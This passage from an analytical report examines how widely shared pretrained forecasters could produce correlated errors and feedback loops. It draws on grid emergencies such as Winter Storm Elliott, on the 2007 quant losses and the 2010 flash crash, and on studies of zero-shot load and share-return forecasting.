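variance of total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The square root gives the typical size of the combined error. Averaging the N forecasts of a single quantity would divide this variance by N². Since the average of n independent forecasts has variance σ²/n, the effective number of independent forecasters is

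N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten utilities with a typical error of 100 MW each, the formulas give these values:

| Error correlation ρ | Combined error | Effective number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 316 MW | 10 |
| 0.3 | 608 MW | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 854 MW | 1.4 |
| 1 (identical) | 1,000 MW | 1 |

Adding forecasters soon helps very little, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.7, a thousand forecasters are equivalent to no more than 1.43 independent ones.

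A constant bias does not affect ρ, which measures only how errors vary together around their averages. If a shared defect made each of the ten forecasts 50 MW too low on average, the total would be 500 MW too low on average, even at ρ = 0.

### How similar are pretrained forecasters' errors?

No published test appears to have measured ρ for one pretrained forecaster serving many users with different series. The closest studies compare different models on the same series.

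Das, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, tested six zero-shot forecasters, including TimesFM-3, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0, on temperatures, electricity loads, share prices and commodity prices. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.86 to 0.94 for each type of data. At a correlation of 0.9, six models are equivalent to about 1.1 independent forecasters, so averaging their forecasts gives a user little protection.

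These figures do not show that pretraining makes the models err alike. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (Fracarolli and Riezler, 2026) compared 14 methods on intensive-care patient records, and pairs that shared no pretraining had similar error correlations.

| Pair of methods | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| Moirai and TiRex-2, both pretrained | 0.91 |
| Moirai and PatchTST, a network trained on the hospital data | 0.92 |
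| Moirai and a rule that repeats the last value | 0.90 |
| Any two of seven other networks trained on the hospital data | 0.91–0.95 |
| A pretrained forecaster and one of those seven networks | 0.81–0.84 |

The likely reason is that an error is the difference between a forecast and an outcome, and both methods forecast the same outcome. If a patient's blood pressure drops without warning, every forecast is too high. Two methods that share nothing can therefore have highly correlated errors, but they don't always. In an ensemble of infectious-disease models, *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found correlations that often exceeded 0.95 within families of models but were much weaker or negative between families.

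Overlapping training data could also lead different pretrained models to make similar errors. Meyer and colleagues found that each development team had assembled its own combination of datasets, though some popular datasets appeared in more than one. Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used only for testing. Nobody appears to have measured whether models that share more training data make more similar errors.

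Research on a related type of model suggests that different models might make the same mistakes if they are trained in similar ways. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined six models that make predictions from tables rather than time series, all pretrained in a similar way on synthetic data. They failed on nearly the same cases, with a Q-statistic of 0.961, where 0 means independent failures. Q is usually larger than the ordinary correlation for the same data, so it is not comparable with the values of ρ above.

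### Shared model or shared surprise?

Users of the same model can make the same mistake at the same time because an unexpected event affects them all, such as a heatwave that their shared weather forecast missed. They can also do so because the model has a defect, such as a tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Switching some users to other models would help only with the defect.

An experiment could separate the two causes:

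1. **Data.** Collect demand records from ten utilities for the same dates, all later than the models' training data.
2. **Forecasts.** Forecast every series with several pretrained models of similar accuracy, using windows of the same length.
3. **Same model.** For each pair of utilities, calculate the error correlation when both use the same model.
4. **Different models.** Calculate it again for the same pair and dates when each utility uses a different model.

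The surprises are the same in steps 3 and 4, so the difference between the two correlations is an estimate of how much correlation the shared model adds. If ρ were 0.7 with one model and 0.6 with different models, using different models would reduce the combined error in the example only from 854 to 800 MW. The experimenters would also have to score extreme hours separately, since a defect might matter only when many users encounter the same unusual pattern. Because pretrained models may share defects, the comparison should include a model trained separately for each utility.

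Das and colleagues' results suggest that forecasters also make the same mistakes because they lack the same information. They had a language model forecast from the numerical history together with dated records of events. On weather and electricity, its errors had a correlation of only 0.31 to 0.51 with those of the pretrained forecasters. Combining its forecasts with a purely numerical one reduced the error by 21% for weather and 13% for electricity, compared with the best single component, so the low correlation was not just the result of extra mistakes by the language model. Some apparent surprises were therefore predictable with information beyond the numerical history. An operator may gain more diversity from a new source of information than from a second pretrained forecaster.

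### Evidence from language models

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measures the errors of identical copies more directly, in language models. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded in a simulated market. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%), and using 40 copies did not help. The correlation between errors from different model families was 0.40.

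These numbers may not transfer to pretrained forecasters. The "predictions" were answers to factual questions about common misconceptions, not forecasts of future events. All copies also received the same questions, while utilities supply different histories. Begin and colleagues identified preference optimization, which trains a model towards answers that people or a scoring model prefer, as the main cause. In one 8B model, it raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80. Pretrained forecasters learn by reducing forecast error, so this cause is normally absent.

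*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) did use real events, drawing on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research. But the shared outcome inflates this measure too, because each error is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If one forecaster always answers 50% and another always answers 60%, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, even though neither has learned anything from the other.

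Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the true outcome explained this shift, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, with forecasts much more accurate than those of any of the three models, so less expert users might defer to the models more. Unlike these users, software that acts on a forecast automatically is designed to follow it.

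### How adoption strengthens feedback

Shared forecasts can also destabilize the linear loop, in which the outcome equals a + b × forecast. Suppose b is −1.2 when all the water heaters and car chargers in a region respond to one demand forecast. If only some of them respond, the magnitude of b shrinks in proportion to their share. The last column shows how an initial gap of 10 MW between the forecast and the level at which the loop would settle changes over time.

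| Share following the forecast | b | Gap after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.12 | 1.2 MW |
| 50% | −0.6 | 6 MW |
| 90% | −1.08 | 10.8 MW |
| 100% | −1.2 | 12 MW |

If each forecast repeats the last outcome, the swings die out when fewer than about 83% of the devices follow the forecast, and grow when more do. A trial with 10% of the devices would look excellent and would not reveal the instability at full adoption.

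Using two models, even from different companies, does not help if both respond the same way to the same history. If half the devices follow one model and half follow another, but both models predict that the last outcome will repeat, b is still −1.2. If the second model instead predicts the average of the last two outcomes, the swings die out. These results come from the linear equation, and nobody appears to have measured how adoption of a pretrained forecaster changes b.

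### Is a shared model still the better choice?

A shared model may be accurate enough to make up for the added correlation. Suppose the correlation ρ between ten utilities' errors is 0.7 with a shared model and 0.6 with separate models, and the separate models have errors of 100 MW each. The shared model then produces a smaller combined error if each utility's error falls below 94 MW. If ρ were only 0.3 with separate models, each error would have to fall below 71 MW. A shared model that cuts each utility's error by 10% therefore lowers the combined error in the first case and raises it in the second. Nobody has measured the difference in correlation, so it is unclear which case is realistic.

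Local data might reduce the correlation, since each utility supplies its own history and can fine-tune the model on it. Bommasani and colleagues found that fine-tuning a base model led to fewer shared failures than keeping its weights fixed and training only a new output layer. This supports the argument, although they tested image and text classification. Zero-shot users do no fine-tuning. The hospital networks also show that local training does not guarantee different errors when the data and outcomes are the same.

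Developers could also deliberately train diverse models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes how to produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. One way is to train each model on a separate part of the data. If each of three models then has an independent 10% chance of failing on a case, there is a 0.1% chance that all three fail. Another way is to train repeatedly on the same data with different random seeds. This provably works if the training method is stable, meaning that with the same seed it usually gives the same answer even when trained on a fresh sample.

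Neither approach can add information that is missing from the data. If one case in 1,000 is of a rare type, a dataset of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case every model trained on it may fail on that type. Reducing this chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples. The proofs cover yes-or-no classification, and Cohen and colleagues leave predicting quantities such as electricity demand to future work.

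### Making actions less simultaneous

Regulators can also spread out the actions without changing the forecasts. In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to wait for a random time, by default up to 600 seconds, before they start charging or change the charging rate. Chargers must support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable. The draft regulations set 30 June 2022 as the start date. The rule applies whether or not a charger uses a forecast.

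If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each responded to the same cheap tariff, demand would jump by 700 MW at once. If each charger waited a random time of up to ten minutes, demand would rise by about 1.2 MW per second, which gives power plants and batteries time to respond. Demand would still be 700 MW higher after ten minutes, so a random delay softens a sudden jump but cannot correct a shared forecast that is wrong for the whole evening. Chargers can also still act at the same moment if their owners cancel the delay, or while they are providing certain demand-response services to the grid, which are exempt from it.

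## What do forecast failures in power grids show?

A grid operator uses a forecast to choose most of its power plants a day ahead. If demand then stays above the forecast for a whole evening, the operator needs plants that are already running or can start in time. In the main case below, a winter storm in 2022, the forecasts came from older models trained on local data, and people could overrule them. Researchers have also tested pretrained forecasters on grid data, but no power plant started or stopped because of those forecasts.

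### From a load forecast to a running power plant

Load is the demand for electricity on a grid. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 US states and Washington, D.C., describes how it forecasts load and schedules plants in PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023):

1. **Weather.** Three companies supply hourly forecasts for 28 weather stations, starting six days ahead. PJM averages them, giving more weight to the companies with the better record.
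2. **Load forecast.** Several models trained on three years of data turn the weather into load forecasts. Software combines these into one forecast and updates it every hour.
3. **Adjustment.** Staff correct the next day's forecast for known biases in the models and agree on the final version with the dispatchers in the control room.
4. **Unit commitment.** This is the choice of which plants to start. A day-ahead market makes a first selection from buyers' and sellers' bids. PJM then adds plants if its own load forecast plus reserves requires more.
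5. **Dispatch.** During the day, PJM raises and lowers the plants' output to match demand.

Wind and solar forecasts matter in the same way, because 1,000 MW of missing wind power leaves the same gap as 1,000 MW of extra demand. Errors are hardest to correct after step 4, because some plants need many hours' notice to start. On the first evening of the storm, about 3,000 MW of PJM's plants could no longer start in time.

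People can change the forecast in step 3 and the response to it in steps 4 and 5, so the process is closer to advisory than to fully automated.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Arctic air reached the PJM region on Friday 23 December 2022. The temperature fell further that day than on almost any other day on record, and demand rose far above the forecast.

| | 23 December | 24 December |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak | 126,968 MW | 121,723 MW |
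| Actual peak | 136,010 MW | 131,113 MW |
| Forecast too low by | 9,042 MW (6.6%) | 9,390 MW (7.2%) |

PJM blames the combination of extreme weather and a holiday weekend, for which its models had almost no precedent. The training data ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022 and included no cold this severe. Demand had been this high before, though. According to slides by Sotkiewicz (2023), PJM's ten highest winter peaks all exceeded 136,010 MW and occurred between 2007 and January 2019, so the training data contained none of them. Older data also have a drawback, because the relationship between temperature and demand changes as customers install solar panels and new appliances.

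The staff's adjustments improved the forecast for 23 December but probably worsened the one for 24 December. On 22 December they raised the next day's forecast peak from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW, which removed about a fifth of the error. On 23 December, demand was at first lower than forecast. The team attributed this to the holiday and expected the effect to last into Christmas Eve. Its final forecast for 24 December was about 2,300 MW below the preliminary one, which increased the error by the same amount. PJM had overestimated holiday demand in earlier years and changed its procedures to correct this, which may have made the holiday explanation more convincing. A forecaster that gives great weight to the latest readings could make the same mistake just before a cold front arrives.

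### How much of the emergency came from the forecast?

The forecast error alone would not have caused an emergency. PJM began 23 December with about 158,000 MW of capacity, roughly 31,000 MW more than the forecast peak of about 127,000 MW.

| Change on 23 December | Margin left |
|---|---|
| Planned capacity minus forecast peak | 31,000 MW |
| Demand exceeds the forecast by 9,000 MW | 22,000 MW |
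| Outages grow by 19,600 MW between 5 a.m. and 6 p.m. | 2,400 MW |

The calculation leaves out exports and plants that ran below full output, but it fits what the operators saw. For part of the hour before 6 p.m., PJM's fastest reserves fell below the required 1,667 MW. Outages used up nearly two thirds of the margin and the forecast error a little under a third. Either alone would have left more than 11,000 MW of margin.

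A perfect load forecast would have led PJM to schedule more plants, but many of those might have failed too. By the next morning, about 47,000 MW was unavailable. The forced outage rate reached 24%, while PJM had expected 5% to 10% based on recent cold spells. Gas plants accounted for about 70% of the outages. In 92% of cases, owners reported the failure less than an hour ahead or only after it had happened, so the scheduling software had false data about which plants could run.

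PJM also overestimated demand response, in which customers reduce their electricity use on request. It expected a cut of 4,336 MW on 23 December and got about 1,100 MW. The load forecast was therefore the most accurate of the three predictions the plan depended on.

The cold caused all these errors by increasing demand and freezing equipment and gas wells, so demand was highest when supply was lowest. Reserves that would cover either problem alone can be too small for both together, just as the correlated errors of several utilities add up instead of cancelling.

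PJM's operators kept the power on for all its customers. They cut exports, called on demand response, borrowed up to 1,500 MW from a group of northeastern grids and ordered plants to run above their normal maximum. A federal order then allowed plants to exceed their pollution limits. The operators also decided against a procedure that would have called on all available generation and demand response at once. The procedure could have worsened network overloads and would have drained the pumped-storage reservoirs, which the operators were rationing by hand. A fixed rule that triggered it whenever reserves ran low could have done considerable harm.

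Other grids did worse. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by the US energy regulator FERC and the reliability standards body NERC, found that utilities in the Southeast had to cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand, the largest controlled cut in the history of the eastern US grid. At the worst moment, 90,500 MW of generation had failed unexpectedly. According to Power Magazine, FERC and NERC also found that most grid operators had underestimated demand, one by as much as 11.6% a day ahead. Here too, the forecasts contributed to the shortage, but failed power plants made it far worse.

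PJM's later record shows how averages can hide such days. The trade publication RTO Insider reports that PJM's peak forecasts for November 2025 had an error of 1.17%, about a sixth of the error during Elliott. In a winter storm in late January 2026, PJM's errors were again relatively high, but this time it overestimated demand. Adding a margin to every storm forecast after Elliott would have made those errors larger.

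### The emergency of October 2026

PJM faced another emergency in October 2026, and load forecasting does not appear to have caused it. On 9 October, PJM (2026) warned of tight conditions on the following Monday and Tuesday. It forecast peaks of about 102,000 and 104,000 MW, well below the peaks during Elliott, but plant owners had scheduled outages of about 70,000 MW of generation. That amount is normal for the season, when owners do maintenance because demand is usually low.

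The emergency continued into Wednesday. PJM's *Operations Update* (2026) describes the measures taken, including demand response, a recall of plants from maintenance and a federal order that let PJM move data centres onto backup generators if necessary. PJM attributed the shortage to unusually warm weather and planned outages. Trujillo (2026), in *PJM, DOE Declare Energy Grid Emergency Amid Record-Breaking Warm Temperatures*, also cites heat and high demand. PJM had three days' warning from its load forecast.

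The older assumption that autumn demand leaves room for maintenance failed. Souder (2026), PJM's head of system operations, writes in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that the spring and autumn lulls are no longer dependable, partly because demand from data centres has grown. Because this change is slow, a forecaster can adapt to it one day at a time while a maintenance schedule agreed months earlier still reflects the old pattern, so accurate daily forecasts do not prevent the shortage.

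### How do pretrained forecasters perform on grid data?

Two tests from 2026 led to opposite conclusions about zero-shot forecasts of the next day's load. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) judged five pretrained models far too inaccurate for grid operation without further training. Six months later, in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) found that zero-shot Chronos-2 beat all four networks trained on the local data when no model received future weather data.

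| | Za'ter and Hodge (April) | Kaljevic and colleagues (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Texas load zones, every 5 minutes | New England, California and one utility, hourly |
| Pretrained models | TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt, Moirai, MOMENT, Tiny Time Mixer | TimesFM 2.5, Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0, TiRex |
| History supplied | At most 2 days | At least 10 days |
| Zero-shot error | 7.8–12.3% of peak load | 2.7–4.0% of actual load |
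| Error after fine-tuning | 2.8–3.1% of peak load | 2.6–3.2% of actual load (Chronos-2 only) |

Using the same unit for both tests would make the Texas errors look even worse, because dividing by the peak gives a smaller percentage than dividing by the actual load. The short history is a more likely cause of the gap. A model that forecasts a Monday from two days of readings has only weekend data, whereas ten days include the previous Monday. The Texas test also used older models and smaller areas, whose demand is usually harder to forecast. Kaljevic and colleagues tried several lengths of history for each pretrained model and reported the best result, which may overstate those models' accuracy. Nobody appears to have repeated the Texas test with newer models and a longer history to separate these causes.

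Fine-tuning on a year of Texas data removed most of the error. TimesFM's error fell from 7.8% to 2.8% for load, from 9.3% to 3.7% for solar power and from 8.7% to 3.8% for wind. It was then only slightly more accurate than networks trained only on the Texas data, the best of which had an error of 3.1% for load.

In Za'ter and Hodge's tests, the best pretrained model fine-tuned on a fifth of the data had a load error of 5.1%, compared with 3.8% for an LSTM network trained on the full year. The LSTM also had lower errors for solar and wind. These results contradict the paper's claim that pretrained models fine-tuned on a fifth of the data often beat older networks trained on all of it. Pretraining had a clearer benefit at solar sites absent from the training data, where the fine-tuned TimesFM had an error of 4.7% and the LSTM 12.4%. The case for using these models is therefore stronger at a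 new solar farm with no records than on an established grid with years of data.

### When the weather forecast is poor

Kaljevic and colleagues also supplied future covariates, mainly temperatures. For California they included the shares of solar and wind power, and for New England the grid operator's demand forecast. They then added random noise to these covariates. At level 1, the noise is about as large as the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of the covariate, and at level 5 it is five times as large. The table gives the average percentage error of zero-shot Chronos-2.

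| Future covariates | New England | Utility | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44% | 2.86% | 2.72% |
| Exact | 1.92% | 2.31% | 2.47% |
| Noise level 1 | 2.80% | 2.62% | 3.25% |
| Noise level 5 | 9.14% | 5.47% | 5.65% |

Inaccurate future covariates can make forecasts worse than using none. In California, even moderate noise raised the error above the level without future covariates, and the strongest noise at least roughly doubled the error on all three datasets. The past covariate values in Chronos-2's window were accurate, so nothing there indicated that the future ones were unreliable. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of the noise in New England and California but not at the utility.

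TimesNet, a network trained on each dataset, was more robust, with an error of 3.72% in California at level 5. Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that it relies more on regular cycles, which random noise disturbs less, but they did not test this explanation. An operator would therefore choose TimesNet over the fine-tuned Chronos-2 only if they expected poor weather forecasts.

### Peaks on local cables

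A forecaster's average error across a whole grid is a poor guide to its error on local peaks, which can overload a cable. In *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*, Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts up to four days ahead on 200 German feeders. Each feeder is a cable that carries power from a local transformer to homes, 36 on average. Zero-shot Chronos-2 had the lowest average error (3.8 kW, against 4.2 kW for the best model trained on the feeders). Its 90% intervals covered 89.8% of all readings.

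During peaks in consumption, its error nearly doubled to 7.3 kW and its coverage fell to 79%. Chronos-Bolt's intervals covered 62% of all readings and only 43% of those during peaks. Some of the drop is unavoidable because the researchers selected the peaks after the fact, as in the freeway test. But TabPFN-TS reached 81% on the same peaks by giving wider intervals.

Za'ter and Hodge, by contrast, rated Chronos-Bolt's forecast ranges the best among the models they tested. They had fine-tuned it on Texas data, while Kaas and colleagues kept its weights fixed. Good calibration after fine-tuning may therefore not carry over to zero-shot use. Single feeders are also much more erratic than whole load zones.

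The cost of a missed peak depends on the policy as well as the model. Suppose a utility restricts car charging whenever the forecast crosses a threshold. Kaas and colleagues' results for Chronos-2 show the trade-off:

| Forecast that triggers the action | Share of peak readings caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 72% | 79% |
| 95th percentile | 98% | 38% |

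With the higher percentile, the utility would miss almost no peaks, but more than six in ten alarms would restrict charging unnecessarily. The evaluation counted about 16% of all readings as peaks because real overloads are too rare to test, so the model might do worse on a real overload.

Every model had an advantage it would not have in practice, because the weather data came from forecasts made only one to three hours ahead, while the load forecasts extended to four days. Without weather data, Chronos-2's average error rose to 4.8 kW.

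### One weather forecast, many utilities

All three studies score each grid or feeder separately, so they do not measure errors that many utilities make together. A shared weather forecast can cause such errors. As an invented example, suppose that demand at each of ten utilities rises by 40 MW for every 1 °C fall in temperature. If all ten use a forecast that is 2 °C too warm, they underestimate demand by 800 MW in total.

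Using different weather forecasts would usually reduce this total, but some shared error would remain because neighbouring utilities face the same weather. PJM uses three weather companies, which offers some protection, but less if all three rely on similar weather models. The risk would grow if most utilities adopted one system, such as Google's WeatherNext 2, though an accurate enough system could still reduce the total error.

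Kaljevic and colleagues' test does not measure this risk because its noise was independent and averaged zero, so errors in different hours tended to cancel. A cold front that arrives six hours early makes the temperature forecast wrong in the same direction for six hours and for every utility in its path. The researchers acknowledge that real weather forecast errors can persist and be biased.

Winter Storm Elliott shows that utilities can also make the same error when the weather forecast is broadly right. According to FERC and NERC, forecasts predicted severe cold for 23 and 24 December as early as 14 December. Most grid operators still underestimated demand, so much of the shared error probably arose when their models converted temperature into demand. Changing weather suppliers would have done little to reduce that part of the error.

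A pretrained forecaster might have helped if its training data included demand during similar cold. But Ashok and colleagues found that such models become much less accurate when a covariate moves beyond the range in their input window, as temperature could have during Elliott. None of the three grid studies measures accuracy during storms separately, so it is unknown whether a pretrained forecaster would have been more accurate than PJM's models.

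## What do failures in automated trading show?

Orders based on a price forecast move the price itself, sometimes within seconds, whereas a wrong demand forecast does not change the weather. Trading combines this feedback with mistakes that many users make at the same time. Two well-documented incidents, in August 2007 and on 6 May 2010, show how automated trading can fail in this way, though neither involved a pretrained forecaster. Researchers have tested pretrained forecasters on share returns, but without sending orders to a market.

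### From a forecast to an order

A return is the percentage change in a price over a period, such as an hour or a day. A fund that forecasts the returns of many shares often cares most about their ranking, because it buys the shares with the highest forecasts and sells short those with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if their prices fall.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, describe a simple rule of this kind, which bets that yesterday's price movements will partly reverse. For each of N shares,

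weight = −(1/N) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return of all N shares)

A positive weight means buying and a negative one means selling short. With four shares and invented numbers, the rule works like this:

1. **Forecast.** Yesterday A returned +3%, B +1%, C −1% and D −3%. The rule expects the opposite ranking today.
2. **Positions.** The fund puts $100 million on each side. It holds short positions of $75 million in A and $25 million in B, and buys $25 million of C and $75 million of D.
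3. **Orders.** Software compares these targets with the fund's existing holdings and trades the difference.
4. **Price impact.** Buying D uses up the cheapest offers, so its price rises. Selling A pushes its price down.
5. **Next forecast.** Both movements enter the returns that the software uses tomorrow.

The forecast is therefore partly self-fulfilling at first. Once D has outperformed, the reversal rule sells it, which dampens the movement. A forecaster that extends recent trends would instead predict a further rise, and the fund would buy more.

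When a fund splits a very large order into small pieces, software can decide how fast to trade them by forecasting how much the rest of the market will trade.

### August 2007: many funds, similar positions

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful computer-driven share funds suffered record losses. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions, so they applied the reversal rule to US shares and calculated what it would have earned.

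| Date | Simulated return |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% |

The trading rule lost 6.85% in three days, which was 7.6 times the standard deviation expected from the previous year's returns. But it lost only 0.43% over the whole week, so a fund that kept its positions until Friday would have recovered almost all of that loss.

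Many funds could not wait, because they traded with borrowed money. Suppose a fund has $25 million of its own and holds $100 million of shares bought and $100 million sold short, which is leverage of 8 to 1 and the maximum its lender allows. If it loses $2 million, its capital falls to $23 million, and the limit on its total positions falls from $200 million to $184 million. It has to close $16 million of positions, eight dollars for every dollar lost. Those trades push prices against every other fund with similar holdings, and those funds then lose money and have to close positions too.

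Khandani and Lo propose that one or more large portfolios started this chain by selling quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. The portfolios that overlapped most with the first sellers lost the most. In a follow-up also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) use records of individual trades to date the main sell-off to the morning of Monday 6 August. They also infer that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, withdrew capital from 8 August, which left fewer buyers to absorb the sales. They call all of these hypotheses speculative because the evidence is indirect.

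If they are right, the funds lost money because their positions were correlated. Their forecasts may not have been bad, as Friday's rebound suggests. Funds with the same holdings and the same need to sell count as only a few independent funds, much like forecasters with correlated errors. These funds came to hold similar positions because they built portfolios with similar methods, even though they didn't share a model. A shared pretrained forecaster could produce the same overlap if it led many funds to rank shares alike.

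### 6 May 2010: selling in step with volume

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated this "flash crash". MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly it sold. The program thus used recent volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb, but volume stopped being a reliable guide as prices fell.

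High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They normally hold only a few thousand at a time, so they soon began to resell. The resales raised trading volume, which made the program sell faster. In about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Volume was high even though buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

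The linear equation for feedback describes this loop too. Suppose that other traders exchange a contracts a minute regardless, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times in the next minute. Then

next minute's volume = a + 0.09 × m × last minute's volume

so the feedback coefficient b is 0.09m. If m is 1, volume settles only 10% above a. If m is 6, it settles at more than twice a. Above about 11, both volume and selling keep growing until the order is complete. These values of m are invented, but they show how a cautious-looking limit of 9% can fail when other programs pass the same contracts around.

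At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The program kept selling until about 2:51 and completed the order in 20 minutes. The same company had earlier sold as many contracts by combining manual trading with algorithms that also considered price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

The crisis in individual shares came next and had a different cause. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically because prices had crossed preset limits. Each pause was sensible on its own, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% away from prices a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them. A fallback such as an automatic pause can therefore cause a shared failure if many firms trigger it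 at once.

The selling program's share of the blame is disputed. The regulators did not name the company behind it, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm said that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily and that its own had not been disruptive. The firm had an obvious interest in saying this, but according to the regulators' figures, longer-term sellers together sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, and the program's 35,000 were less than half of that total.

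The high-frequency traders had not malfunctioned either. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined transaction records and found that these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Their usual trading was enough to spread the damage once a large seller sold without regard to price, so testing each program on its own could easily have missed the danger.

### How well do pretrained forecasters predict returns?

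Pretrained forecasters do poorly on short-term share returns. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) used TimesFM and Chronos to make zero-shot forecasts of the hourly returns of 1,000 US shares. The forecasts were almost flat near zero, and their ranking of the shares had little relation to the actual ranking. Wan and colleagues call this combination "forecast collapse". They also cite a large 2025 evaluation by Rahimikia and colleagues, in which pretrained forecasters predicted share returns poorly both zero-shot and after fine-tuning.

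To find the cause, the researchers trained a small network on the share data. It read 96 hours of one share's history and forecast the next hour. They measured two properties of its forecasts:

- **Amplitude** is the spread of the forecasts across shares divided by the spread of the actual values. A flat forecast has an amplitude near 0.
- **Information coefficient (IC)** is the correlation across shares between forecast and outcome in the same hour, averaged over all trading hours. It shows how well the forecasts separate the better shares from the worse ones.

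| Target | Training objective | Amplitude | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Squared error | 0.027 | 0.046 |
| Return | IC only | 25.3 | 0.124 |
| Return | CalibRank | 1.8 | 0.126 |
| Change in volume | Squared error | 0.391 | 0.530 |

The network forecast volume far better than returns with the same training, because volume is more predictable. The network's design alone therefore cannot explain the collapse.

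CalibRank, the proposed remedy, minimizes the squared error minus λ times the IC, so a larger λ gives ranking more weight. At λ = 1 it nearly tripled the IC, but the forecasts varied 1.8 times as much as the returns, and the squared error more than tripled. A related version with λ = 0.1 had almost the same IC and an amplitude of 0.875. That comparison used the test data, so a user would have to choose λ on separate data.

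CalibRank also raised the average IC of twelve other network designs from 0.062 to 0.123. All twelve learned from the share data, so these gains do not show that the method would work for a pretrained forecaster.

### Why can a flat forecast be correct and still do harm?

Suppose that each return is the sum of a predictable part μ and noise that nobody can foresee. The forecast with the lowest squared error is μ, so the best forecast varies only as much as μ does. If R² is the share of the variance that is predictable, then

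amplitude of the best forecast = √R²

On the hourly returns, simple fitted models achieved an R² of 0.0044. If the returns were no more predictable than that, the ideal forecast's amplitude would be √0.0044, or about 0.07, times the target's. Better models might find more predictability, so the true limit could be higher. On the 97 tasks of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, the same procedure reached a median R² of 0.56. TimesFM and Chronos kept about three quarters of the target's amplitude on the more predictable tasks and less than 6% on the six least predictable ones.

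The small network's return forecasts were flat partly because returns are hard to predict and partly because of an error in training. Wan and colleagues estimate that the forecasts should have been about 1.7 times as large.

Rescaling the forecasts would not fix the ranking, because standard training scores each series separately. The researchers construct two sets of forecasts for a pair of series. Both sets have exactly the same squared error, but the average information coefficient (IC) is 0.371 for one and 0.032 for the other. None of the 18 training objectives they reviewed, including those of Chronos-2, TiRex and Moirai, scores the series jointly.

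What a flat or an exaggerated forecast does to a fund depends on its policy.

| Policy | Nearly flat forecasts | Forecasts 25 times too large |
|---|---|---|
| Trade only if the expected gain exceeds the cost | Almost no trades | Many trades that lose money after costs |
| Make each position proportional to its forecast | Tiny positions | Positions 25 times too large |
| Rescale all positions to a fixed total | Full-size positions based on tiny differences | The same positions as with correctly scaled forecasts |

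Under the first policy, a flat forecast is useless but safe because it rarely triggers a trade. If hourly returns have a standard deviation of 1% and a trade costs 0.1%, forecasts with an amplitude of 0.027 have a standard deviation of 0.027% and would almost never exceed the cost.

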